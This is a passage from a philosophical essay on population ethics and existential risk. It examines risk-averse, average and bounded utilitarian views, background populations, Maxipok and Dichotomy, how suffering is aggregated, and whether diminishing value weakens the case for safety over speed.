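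With a weight of p^1.5, however, the happy future counts as though its probability were about one in 32 million, and the miserable one as though it were 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has almost five times the weight of the happy one, so preventing extinction makes things worse, and a moderately risk-averse utilitarian should prefer to hasten it.

Pettigrew also suggests that this may apply even to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines a mountaineer deciding for a group whether to attempt a dangerous climb. Most of the group would take the risk, but Pettigrew thinks the mountaineer should turn back because a few would not. If we should likewise give extra weight to risk-averse people when choosing for future generations, we might all have reason to hasten extinction. He says many will see this as a reason to reject the utilitarian premises, but he remains agnostic about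 what to conclude.

His result depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. Lowering it from one in 10 million to one in 25 million, with the same weight and his other figures unchanged, makes preventing extinction better again.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. Suppose that Ann faces the first choice in their example about small and large benefits, and Bob faces the second. Giving both what they prefer can lead to the same chances of someone getting each benefit as giving both what they don't prefer. An impartial person would presumably be indifferent between the two, which suggests that preferences about risk don't always reflect what is best for people. And the mountaineer may have to turn back simply because it is wrong to expose people to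 serious harm without their consent.

Deferring to future people is harder still, because our choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a couple who could have a child now, whose life would go either very well or very badly, or a different child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The first child would be risk-averse and the second would love risk. If the parents defer to the risk attitude of whichever child they have, they should have had the other one. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* raises the more general problem that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects them plausibly when the population is fixed and still works when different people might exist.

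These objections don't apply to a utilitarian who is personally risk-averse. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that even such a person could do better by directly reducing the chance of a miserable future, for example by preventing permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in the risk of misery, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since people want to have children. Violent means, such as powerful weapons, might make a long and miserable future more likely.

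## Does the value of a galaxy depend on what exists elsewhere?

Most of the calculations so far assume that nobody lives outside the galaxies we settle. If that is wrong, the second galaxy we settle might be the trillionth inhabited galaxy in the universe. Total utilitarians can ignore this, because each galaxy adds its own welfare to the sum whatever happens elsewhere. On theories that average welfare or put a ceiling on value, other inhabitants can greatly change how much the second galaxy adds.

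### Separability

An axiology is separable if its ranking of two outcomes never depends on people the choice doesn't affect. In Tarsney and Thomas's formal definition, X and Y are two populations we could bring about, and Z contains everyone who will exist either way. Separability requires that X together with Z is better than Y together with Z if and only if X is better than Y.

The background population, Z, includes past people and animals, and any aliens too far away for us to affect. It can also include future beings whose identities depend on what we do. For example, if our choice changes which mice are born, but not how many mice live at each level of welfare, the mice are part of the background.

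Total and critical-level utilitarianism are separable. So is prioritarianism, which also adds up a contribution from each life but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Average utilitarianism and variable-value views aren't separable, because a person's effect on the average depends on how everyone else fares.

Bounded total utilitarianism ranks outcomes in the same order as total utilitarianism when no risk is involved, so what exists elsewhere can affect only how it ranks gambles. Suppose that value is R/(R+1), where R is the number of inhabited galaxies in the whole universe, and that we can either settle one galaxy for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of settling two and otherwise settle none. If nobody else exists, the certain galaxy is better, because the gamble would need a 75 per cent chance of success to match it. If aliens inhabit 1,000 other galaxies,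 the gamble is better, because it needs a chance of only just over 50 per cent.

Separability for gambles nearly implies linearity. Suppose one galaxy for certain is as good as a gamble that gives two galaxies with probability p and none otherwise. If the background never matters, the same must hold when k galaxies already exist, so k + 1 galaxies for certain are as good as a gamble that gives k + 2 with probability p and k otherwise. Each galaxy therefore adds (1 − p)/p times as much value as the one before. If p is ½, value is linear. If p is larger, the value of each further galaxy shrinks by a constant factor, as in the formula 1 − e^(−R/K).

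### Should ancient Egypt matter?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit objected to average utilitarianism that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Suppose a child would have a welfare of 10 and affect nobody else. On the average view, having the child makes the world better if everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 9, and worse if their average is 11. Discovering that the ancient Egyptians were happier than we thought could therefore count against having the child. Forethought similarly objects to bounded views, finding it absurd that ancient societies or alien civilisations should affect what it is best to do today.

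Defenders of these views can reply that some such dependence is reasonable. Our extinction would end everything good if Earth has the only life in the universe, but if a trillion other planets are flourishing, much of what is good would survive, though our extinction would still be terrible. Anyone who thinks our extinction would be less bad in the second case already rejects separability, and should expect news about aliens to matter. Egalitarians should expect it too, since whether a new person makes the world more equal depends on how well off everyone else is.

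I find this reply fairly convincing about the number of good lives elsewhere. It does much less to explain why the value of a child's life should depend on how happy people were thousands of years ago. So it supports bounded views more than it supports average utilitarianism.

Another option is to ignore everyone outside our causal future, the part of space and time that our actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the ideal of making the world as a whole better, and they show that it can bring people with identical values into conflict.

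In their example, the first of two average utilitarians chooses between creating a person with a welfare of 0, who will die before the second one chooses, and a person with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive then. The second then chooses between creating three people with a welfare of 5 and one person with a welfare of 6. If the first creates the person with 0, the second will ignore that life because it is over and create the one person with 6, so the average will be 3 by the first's count. If the first creates the person with −1, the second will create the three people to raise the average, which will be 3.5. The first therefore creates the person with −1, though both would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three people with 5.

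### The average view in a crowded universe

Suppose that N background lives have an average welfare of a, and we add n lives with a welfare of w. The average changes by

(Na + nw)/(N + n) − a = n(w − a)/(N + n).

A second galaxy with another n lives changes it again, by N/(N + 2n) times as much as the first did. This fraction is close to zero when the background population N is much smaller than a galaxy's population n, and close to 1 when N is much larger.

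For example, suppose each galaxy has 10^21 lives with a welfare of 10, and the background population has an average welfare of 2. If the background contains 10^15 lives, the first galaxy raises the overall average from 2 to almost 10, and the second adds only about 0.000004. If the background contains 10^27 lives, each galaxy raises the average by about 0.000008, and the second adds as much as the first to within about two parts in a million.

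Whether the real background population is large enough depends on which beings count morally. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. The same method gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years. They intend both figures as low estimates.

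| Background | Lives | Second galaxy relative to the first | 20-billionth relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past mammals on Earth | 6.6 × 10^17 | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| Past vertebrates on Earth | 5 × 10^20 | 20% | almost 0 |
| A million galaxies of aliens | 10^27 | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Two trillion galaxies of aliens | 2 × 10^33 | almost 100% | 98% |

Earth's past animals are therefore not enough to make the average view linear. Even the 20 per cent for vertebrates is generous, because 10^21 is roughly the number of biological humans who could live in a galaxy at one time. Over a billion years there could be 10^28 of them, and the second galaxy would then add less than a ten-millionth of what the first did. Counting insects would help, but 10^19 insects replaced every year for 400 million years would total 4 × 10^27, which is still fewer than the 10^28 humans who could live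 in one galaxy.

Someone might also give simpler animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas consider counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a person, which reduces the effective number of mammals to about 10^16, and weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, which reduces it to about 10^13. They point out that either figure is still far larger than the present human population, but both are tiny compared with the population of a galaxy.

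Alien civilisations could make up the difference. The observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as we could reach, and measurements of the curvature of space suggest that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part. If life arises independently in many places, over 99 per cent of it should be beyond our reach. A background of two trillion inhabited galaxies is then possible, but Tarsney and Thomas stress that the existence of alien civilisations is entirely speculative.

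### Which theories become additive?

Tarsney and Thomas prove that several other theories, like average utilitarianism, come to agree with additive theories as the background population grows while its average welfare or its whole distribution of welfare stays fixed. They agree about which outcomes are better and, to any desired precision, about how the sizes of different improvements compare. We need the agreement about sizes to judge whether the second galaxy adds as much as the first.

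- **Average and variable-value views** converge with critical-level utilitarianism. The critical level is the average welfare of the background.
- **Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality** from total or average welfare converge with additive views, and typically with prioritarianism. The penalty has to vary smoothly with the distribution of welfare.
- **Rank-discounted views** converge with total utilitarianism if the weight on better-off people never falls below some positive minimum.

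Even a small background population can reverse the average view's ranking of two options. Without a background, the average view favours doubling the welfare of 10 billion people from 1 to 2 over creating any number of people with welfare 1.5. Tarsney and Thomas's formula implies that about 4.3 billion background lives with an average welfare of zero are enough to make creating 100 billion people with welfare 1.5 better than the doubling.

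No single threshold works for every choice, because a choice that affects more people requires a larger background population. Variable-value views have no general threshold, since some remain close to total utilitarianism up to enormous populations. But they all converge eventually, no matter how quickly the value of quantity levels off. Adding a galaxy to N background lives shifts the average by an amount proportional to 1/N, and the remaining value of quantity shrinks faster than 1/N.

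Geometric rank-discounting, in which the weights shrink towards zero, is an exception. With a large enough background population, it gives almost absolute priority to the worse off. If enough people already have a welfare of 100, adding two people with 99 is better than adding one with 98 and one with 1,000. It can also imply that adding one excellent life does harm that no number of even better lives could make up for. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and describe it as crazy.

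Convergence doesn't fully answer Parfit's objection. In a very large universe the size of the background stops mattering, but its average welfare becomes the critical level. If most of the background consists of small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas expect that level to be close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so the average view would be close to total utilitarianism. If most of it consists of advanced aliens, the level could be anything. Suppose the aliens' welfare averages 12 and our descendants' would average 10. On the average view, each galaxy we settled would then make the universe worse, and settling two would be twice as bad as settling one.

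A large background population also undermines one of the main attractions of average and variable-value views, which is that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole populations. If average welfare in the background population is zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of wonderful ones. If the average is above zero, adding enough barely good lives is worse than adding lives of suffering. Tarsney and Thomas find these implications nearly as counterintuitive as the versions that compare whole populations.

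### How much does survival matter on the average view?

Tarsney and Thomas apply their results to a choice between helping people alive today and preventing a catastrophe. They assume that 10^10 people are alive with a welfare of 1, that a catastrophe has a 50 per cent probability, and that if we avoid it, another 10^17 people with a welfare of 2 will live on Earth. They also assume that the background population has an average welfare of zero, and they rank gambles by expected average welfare.

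The table uses their figures to show how large a reduction in risk would justify giving up 1 per cent of the present generation's welfare.

| Theory | Background lives | Reduction in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 1 in 200 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | any | 1 in 2 billion |

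With no background population, the number of future people hardly matters, and their survival is worth a sacrifice only if they would be better off than people today. With 10^13 background lives, survival becomes 2,000 times as important, but its importance grows with the size of the background rather than the number of future people. Doubling the future population doubles the importance of survival only when the background is much larger than that whole population.

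Tarsney and Thomas conclude that the case for giving great weight to existential risk depends less on additive theories than it seems to. They are right even if there are no aliens, since Earth's past mammals alone could make survival far more important than small improvements to present lives. But the middle case doesn't support linear value, because past animals can make it very important that some large future exists while making it almost irrelevant whether that future fills one galaxy or two.

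### Does a large universe make every ceiling irrelevant?

Tarsney and Thomas's theorems concern averages, inequality and rank, but don't cover views that put a ceiling on total welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that a view with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe will also be approximately linear in practice. They argue that the universe already contains so much value that humanity can make only a small difference to it, and that concave functions are approximately linear over small intervals.

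Whether this is true depends on how value approaches its ceiling. The table gives the value of the second galaxy we settle relative to the first under three bounded formulas, including Forethought's tanh. R is the total number of inhabited galaxies.

| Formula | No background | 1,000 inhabited galaxies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| R/(R+1) | 33% | 99.8% |
| 1 − e^(−R) | 37% | 37% |
| tanh(R) | 27% | 14% |

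The background makes the first formula almost linear for two galaxies, has no effect on the second, and makes the third less linear.

A curve is approximately straight over an interval only if its slope hardly changes there, so it is a mistake to treat a change as small just because it is small compared with everything that already exists. With R/(R+1) and 1,000 galaxies in the background, the slope halves after we add about 415 more. With 1 − e^(−R), it halves every 0.69 galaxies, however many already exist.

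The claim holds only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the background is large enough and the percentage by which the slope falls with each further galaxy approaches zero as the number of galaxies grows. The second is that K, the scale on which value levels off, is far larger than anything we could add. If K is two trillion galaxies, then under the formula 1 − e^(−R/K), the last of our 20 billion galaxies is worth 99 per cent as much as the first, even with no background.

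Suppose a civilisation could settle 20 billion galaxies and 1,000 others were inhabited. With R/(R+1), the last galaxy it settled would add almost nothing compared with the first. With two trillion inhabited galaxies elsewhere, the last would add 98 per cent as much as the first, but if only one in a thousand of those were inhabited, it would add less than 1 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim therefore holds only if aliens are common or K is very large.

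Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that someone with a bounded view should act very much like someone with a linear one, "though caring much more about losses than gains". For changes of equal size, these claims can't both be true. If the value curve is nearly straight, losing a galaxy is only slightly worse than gaining one is good. With 1 − e^(−R), the loss is 2.7 times as bad as the gain is good, because that curve is not close to straight.

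The exponential formula also avoids the objection about ancient societies and aliens because, as the derivation from separability showed, it is the only kind of diminishing value on which a fixed background never affects our choices. But it has an unattractive implication. If a galaxy of misery cancels out a galaxy of happiness, so that R can be negative, ten galaxies of misery are about 12,800 times as bad as one.

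### Counting only the difference we make

We can also stop the background from mattering by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes to the universe. We subtract the value the universe would have had without us from its total value, then apply the bounded function to what remains. If we settle d galaxies that would otherwise have stayed empty, the value of our future might be d/(d+1), however many galaxies aliens inhabit.

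This would explain why a good society around one star could achieve most of what matters even in a universe full of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the ceiling has to be low enough for us to get near it, since otherwise these views are approximately linear too. They object mainly that these views violate stochastic dominance.

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone who purely wants the world to be better must prefer the dominant option. A variant of their example shows how a bounded difference-making view fails this test. In it, all galaxies are equally good, and a fair coin determines whether aliens inhabit one galaxy or none. We must choose between A and B.

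| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited galaxies without us | 1 | 0 |
| Inhabited galaxies if we choose A | 2 | 1 |
| Inhabited galaxies if we choose B | 1 | 20 billion |

A gives the universe an even chance of one or two inhabited galaxies. B gives it an even chance of one or 20 billion, so B stochastically dominates A. But A always adds one galaxy, for a value of 0.5, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 billion galaxies on tails, for an expected value just under 0.5. The view therefore favours A, however many galaxies B would add on tails. If we apply R/(R+1) to the whole universe instead, B is better, with an expected value of 0.75 against 0.58 for A.

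The same problem can arise when several people each care about the difference they make themselves. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risks are linked so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one succeeds. Donors who dislike risk in the difference they make will both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, whereas two risky projects would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, but not that they are immoral.

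The post *Better difference-making views* proposes several ways to avoid these problems. One is to sort the outcomes of each option before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads or tails. In the example, we would compare the worst outcome of B with the worst outcome without us, and the best with the best. B would then make a difference of one galaxy in the first comparison and almost 20 billion in the second, while A would make a difference of one in both, so B would correctly rank above A.

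However, this repair can bring back linear value. Suppose we think aliens are equally likely to inhabit any number of galaxies from zero to many trillions. Then a 50% chance of adding two galaxies shifts almost the whole sorted list of outcomes up by one galaxy, as does adding one galaxy for certain. The two options are therefore almost exactly equal in value, even though the limit on the difference we can make is as low as before.

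## Would a ceiling on value make survival nearly all that matters?

A low ceiling on value seems to make survival even more important than it is on the linear view. If a good society around one star achieves most of the value that is possible, almost any civilisation that survives and does reasonably well will end up near the ceiling. We would then gain little by making the future better, and could concentrate on survival.

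Bostrom's Maxipok rule fits this picture. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship that wasted nearly all of our potential would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. But Maxipok does not distinguish between an OK future and a somewhat better one.

In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi object that the Maxipok rule assumes most futures are "either near-worthless or near-best". They call this assumption Dichotomy in the full version of their argument, *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026). Dichotomy also includes the claim that nothing we do can move the future out of these two clusters. If Dichotomy is true, if we can appreciably change our chance of ending up in the good cluster, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them, then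 the best actions get almost all their value from preventing catastrophe.

### Survival and quality

Let P be the probability that we avoid existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the futures in which we do. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is P × K. An action that changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ therefore adds

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

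Forethought calls the first term the action's existential impact, which comes from making survival more likely, and the second its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if we survive.

The two can conflict. Suppose that terrorists could soon make biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. With K₀ set at 1, the world government adds

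0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04.

The world government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, but under Maxipok we should still choose it, because the rule is to maximise only the probability of survival. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

This example assumes that the loss lasts as long as civilisation does. If the government collapsed after 10,000 years and civilisation then recovered completely, the 5 per cent loss would affect only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. Preventing extinction would then matter far more. Someone might think that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade like this.

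Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that only extinction would be permanent. Whoever first settles a star system may be able to defend it against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last indefinitely. Advanced artificial intelligence could also enforce a constitution for as long as civilisation exists. If only extinction were permanent, dictatorships would eventually end, so we should try to prevent extinction, not every existential catastrophe.

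### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

Nick Beckstead raised a similar objection to "Astronomical Waste" in 2013. He accepted that the future could be enormously valuable, but denied that this makes preventing catastrophe the best way to improve it. Better values, social norms or political institutions might make the whole future slightly better. He proposed replacing Bostrom's maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", with the broader aim of making lasting improvements to civilisation's path, which includes preventing catastrophes.

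On the linear view, a very slight improvement of this kind can be worth a great deal. Making a civilisation of 20 billion galaxies one millionth better adds as much value as settling another 20,000 galaxies. If we are very likely to survive, that improvement is also worth about as much as reducing existential risk by one in a million.

Bostrom replied that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He agreed that the concept is less useful if likely futures vary continuously between very good and very bad. But he thought extinction was "quite dichotomous", and mentioned the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". He also warned that we can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and no longer helps us decide anything.

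His reply doesn't require a ceiling on value. Dichotomy could be true on the linear view if every civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value went on to achieve 90 per cent. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures whatever comes close enough. But people can survive without caring about what is good. An immortal dictator might understand what would make the future better but do something else, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind.

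Readers of *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum defended Bostrom in other ways. One pointed out that he had offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample like the world government can't refute. To reject it, we would need to know how often it goes wrong and whether people would do better with another rule. This reader also suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most permanent changes for the worse leave less than a tenth of the value we could have had, and so count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought rival countries would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last for ever.

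I think these are good defences of Maxipok as practical advice, but they don't show that survival is nearly all that matters on the linear view. Forethought suggests paying attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, and a thousandth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 million.

### How a ceiling hides differences in quality

The table shows why a low ceiling seems to help Maxipok. R is the number of stars that host a society as good as MacAskill's common-sense utopia, or the equivalent in welfare. The first column of values gives R as a fraction of the 10^22 stars within reach. The second gives R/(R+1), so a single such star achieves half of the maximum possible value.

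| Future | Linear | Bounded, R/(R+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| One star | 10^−22 | 0.5 |
| Every star in the Milky Way | one 20-billionth | almost 1 |
| Every star within reach, used 3% as well as possible | 0.03 | almost 1 |
| Half of the stars within reach | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Every star within reach | 1 | 1 |

These futures range in value from worthless to best on the linear view, but on the bounded view every civilisation that spreads beyond a few stars is close to the best, and only extinction and very small civilisations fall far short.

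The 3 per cent row comes from a simple model by Moorhouse and MacAskill. It treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and fewer than one future in a thousand gets above 0.5. A single serious flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. But if the ceiling on value is low, a civilisation can make up for using its stars badly by using a great many.

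A ceiling on value can reverse the relative importance of survival and quality. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and surviving civilisations achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value on average. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, whereas making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80 per cent. If a ceiling means that surviving civilisations achieve 95 per cent on average, the expected value is already 76 per cent. Making survival certain would then raise it to 95 per cent, whereas making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it only to 80 per cent. These figures don't measure how easily we could achieve either improvement.

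A low ceiling would also change the verdict on the world government if the government lowered total welfare by 5 per cent. With 10^22 stars, that loss would hardly reduce value, so preventing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be well worth it. But in Forethought's example, value itself falls by 5 per cent. With a low ceiling, that would take a far greater loss of welfare.

As Forethought notes, survival is nearly all that matters only if the ceiling is low enough for most futures to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, since otherwise survival would add little. The ceiling would meet both conditions if a common-sense utopia got halfway to it. With 100 billion people alive at a time for five billion years, each living for a century, that utopia would contain 5 × 10^18 lives, about 50 million times as many as humanity has had so far. But the argument works only if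 the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, because a ceiling on the value of the whole universe might be far above us or already close.

### What if different groups divide the stars?

Without a ceiling, Dichotomy faces a further problem. Forethought points out that groups with different values might each control part of space. Even if the best way to use a star is thousands of times better than any other, the value of the future could be anywhere between zero and the maximum, depending on what share of the stars belongs to groups that use them well. Slightly increasing that share would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

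A reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that dividing space among enough groups could support Dichotomy, because the differences between them would average out. Suppose a million groups have equal shares and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of using its share well. Between 29.8 and 30.2 per cent of stars would then almost certainly be used well. Nearly all futures with survivors would be about equally good, so we might as well concentrate on surviving until the division.

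The averaging is correct, but we may still be able to change the quality of the future. If we could raise each group's chance from 30 to 33 per cent, for example by spreading better values before anyone settled space, each of these futures would be about 10 per cent better. On the linear view, that is worth as much as raising our chance of survival from 90 to 99 per cent. The reader's conclusion therefore holds only if we can't influence all the groups together.

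### Does a little suffering spoil everything?

So far we have assumed that every star has either a good society around it or nothing, but some might have great suffering instead. How this affects a bounded view depends on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the bounds.

Suppose that g stars are good, each with a society like common-sense utopia, and b stars are bad, each with enough suffering to cancel out one good star when no others exist. Let f(x) = x/(x+1). Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods:

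- **Separate aggregation:** value is f(g) − f(b). We apply the bounds to the good and the bad first, and then subtract.
- **Joint aggregation:** value is f(g − b) if good stars outnumber bad ones, and −f(b − g) if bad stars outnumber good ones. We subtract first, and then apply the bounds.

| Bad stars out of 10^22, the rest being good | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
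| 1 | almost 1 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 60% | −0.2 | almost 0 | almost −1 |

With separate aggregation, a single bad star costs half of everything that the future could achieve. The remaining good stars bring their part of the value almost to 1, while the bad star subtracts 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with today's world, with its wealth of $400 trillion, spending a minute fraction of a cent on bad things. (They put it at less than a ten-millionth of a cent, but one part in 10^22 of that wealth is four millionths of a cent.)

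The result assumes that one good star gets halfway to the ceiling and that the bounds on good and bad are symmetric. If the bounds are symmetric, it always takes as many bad stars to remove half of the achievable value as it takes good stars to achieve half of it. A defender could raise both bounds so that it took a billion stars to get halfway. One bad star would then remove only a billionth of the achievable value, but common-sense utopia would also achieve only a billionth of it, so the view would no longer fit the intuition that motivated it.

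Another option is to give suffering a lower maximum weight than happiness. Suppose bad stars can subtract at most 0.5, however many there are. A universe with 99 per cent of its stars bad and 1 per cent good would then be worth about 0.5, the same as common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably find views like this entirely implausible.

A defender might instead accept the result and say that a civilisation with a whole solar system of torture isn't close to ideal, however well everyone else is doing. This has some appeal, but it gives up Dichotomy. The value of a vast civilisation would be about 1 with no bad stars, 0.5 with one, 0.33 with two and 0.25 with three. Reducing the number of bad stars from two to one would be worth the same as raising the chance of a perfect future by 17 percentage points. Survival would then matter much less than preventing the last few instances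 of terrible suffering.

### Does subtracting first rescue Maxipok?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that bounded views with joint aggregation are probably the only bounded views on which most of the achievable value is easy to reach, as long as the ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes.

They object that it lets tiny changes to the universe greatly change its value. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out the happiness in other galaxies, the total value would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise the value to 0.5.

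A defender can reply that an exact balance between millions of galaxies would almost never happen. On the total view, too, one more good star would make existence better than non-existence, and joint aggregation ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the total view. The row with 40 per cent bad stars seems to me a more serious problem, since it requires no coincidence. That future contains 4 × 10^21 stars surrounded by terrible suffering, and joint aggregation gives it almost the same value as a future with no such stars.

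Even if we accept this, joint aggregation produces three clusters of value rather than two. Vast civilisations with more good than bad have a value of nearly 1, extinction has a value of 0, and vast civilisations with more bad than good have a value of nearly −1. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future adds about 0.01, while moving it from a bad future to a good one adds about 0.02. Under Maxipok, these changes are equally valuable, because extinction and a universe of misery both count as existential catastrophes. For the same reason, moving one percentage point from misery to extinction is no improvement under Maxipok, even though it would add about 0.01.

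### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

These calculations set a floor on how bad an outcome can be as well as a ceiling on how good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that any meaningful floor is implausible under either method. Suppose that 1,000 stars are bad and none are good, for a value of −0.999. With separate aggregation, adding one good star and a trillion more bad ones would raise the value to about −0.5. With joint aggregation, we should accept a gamble with an even chance of cancelling out the existing 1,000 bad stars or adding a trillion more, because its expected value would also be about −0.5.

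Forethought makes the same point with an example called common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. We can let this happen, or create a technology that has probability p of painlessly ending civilisation before the suffering starts. If the technology fails, ten times as many beings will suffer. How high must p be for the technology to be worth creating?

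If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the first option has a value of −1 and the second a value of −10 × (1 − p). The second is better if p, the chance of a painless end, is greater than 0.9. Forethought writes that the second is better if p is less than 0.1, but 0.1 is the upper limit on 1 − p, the chance of the larger hell.

With a floor on value, much less favourable gambles become acceptable. Suppose the badness of x bad stars is x/(x+1). If the original hell counts as one bad star, creating the technology is better as soon as p is above 0.45. If the original hell already covers 1,000 stars, p only has to be above about 0.0009. We would then risk making an enormous hell ten times larger for a less than one in a thousand chance of preventing it. That seems terribly wrong, which is a strong reason to think that each further star full of suffering makes things worse by as much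 as the last.

### One chance in 10^22

If goodness has a low ceiling and badness has no floor, even a minute chance of the worst future can make survival bad in expectation. Suppose that a good future is worth at most 1, about as much as common-sense utopia, and that the worst feasible future has 10^22 bad stars, each worth −1. If q is the chance of the worst future given that we survive, the expected value of survival is at most

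(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10^22,

which is negative once q is above about 10^−22. Forethought concludes that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things we could do. Maxipok recommends the opposite.

With separate aggregation, survival is worse than extinction if the expected number of bad stars is more than one, so the argument doesn't depend on the worst future, in which every star is bad. A one in a billion chance that a billionth of the stars will be bad gives an expected number of 10,000. With joint aggregation, the good stars would easily outweigh these bad ones, so only futures with more bad than good would count against survival. But survival would still be worse than extinction if the chance that every star will be bad were more than 10^−22.

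On the linear view, a one in a billion chance of the worst future would make hardly any difference. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, a one in a million chance of the best outweighs it a thousand times over. The ceiling on goodness is what stops large good futures from compensating for large bad ones.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because beings who would rather die could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. This may be a good reason to think that vast hells are unlikely, but not to put their chance as low as 10^−22, which is roughly the chance of getting 73 heads in a row. Nobody can be that confident that future people will always be able to end their lives, or that nobody will carry out such a threat.

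We could ignore probabilities this small, but then we would have less need of a ceiling, since one of the main reasons for adopting it was to avoid fanaticism about vast goods. Ignoring such tiny probabilities also wouldn't help if the chance of a vast hell were one in a million rather than one in 10^22.

Another reply, noted by Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that our survival could still be good in expectation if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and would be more likely than we are to fill it with suffering. Nobody knows whether either condition holds.

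The best reply is probably that extinction is a poor way to prevent suffering if we can make a terrible future less likely without giving up the good ones. This would support the case for survival only if we could make the chance of a vast hell small enough, and it would make improving the future far more important than making survival more likely. With a ceiling of 1 on goodness and no limit on badness, reducing the chance of the worst future by one in 10^20 would be worth 100 times as much as replacing certain extinction with a certain perfect future.

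## Does diminishing value weaken the case for safety over speed?

If the last galaxies add little value, extinction would destroy less value than Bostrom supposed, which may make safety seem less important. Delay would also lose less value, because the galaxies we lose by waiting are the last ones. Two calculations, neither taken from the literature, show which effect is larger. The first counts only the galaxies lost to delay, while the second also counts the lives of people who die before better technology could have saved them.

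### When delay costs only galaxies

Suppose that humanity has a chance P of surviving, and that survivors settle R galaxies with a value of v(R), where extinction has a value of zero. Each year of delay puts a fraction r of the galaxies out of reach. Raising the chance of survival by dp adds dp × v(R) to expected value. A delay of T years loses about rTR galaxies. Each would have added v′(R), the slope of the value curve at R, but only if we survive, so the expected loss is P × v′(R) × rTR. The gain and the loss are equal when

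T = dp/(P × E × r), where E = R × v′(R)/v(R).

E, the elasticity of value, is the percentage by which value changes when resources change by 1 per cent. When E is lower, a given gain in safety can justify a longer delay.

If value is concave and extinction has a value of zero, E can't be above 1. Concavity means that no galaxy adds more than an earlier one, so the last galaxy adds at most as much as the average galaxy:

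v′(R) ≤ v(R)/R.

Multiplying both sides by R/v(R) gives E ≤ 1. If v(R) is the square root of R, for example, 20 galaxies are worth 4.47, or 0.22 each on average, but the twentieth adds only 0.11. E equals 1 only if every galaxy adds the same amount.
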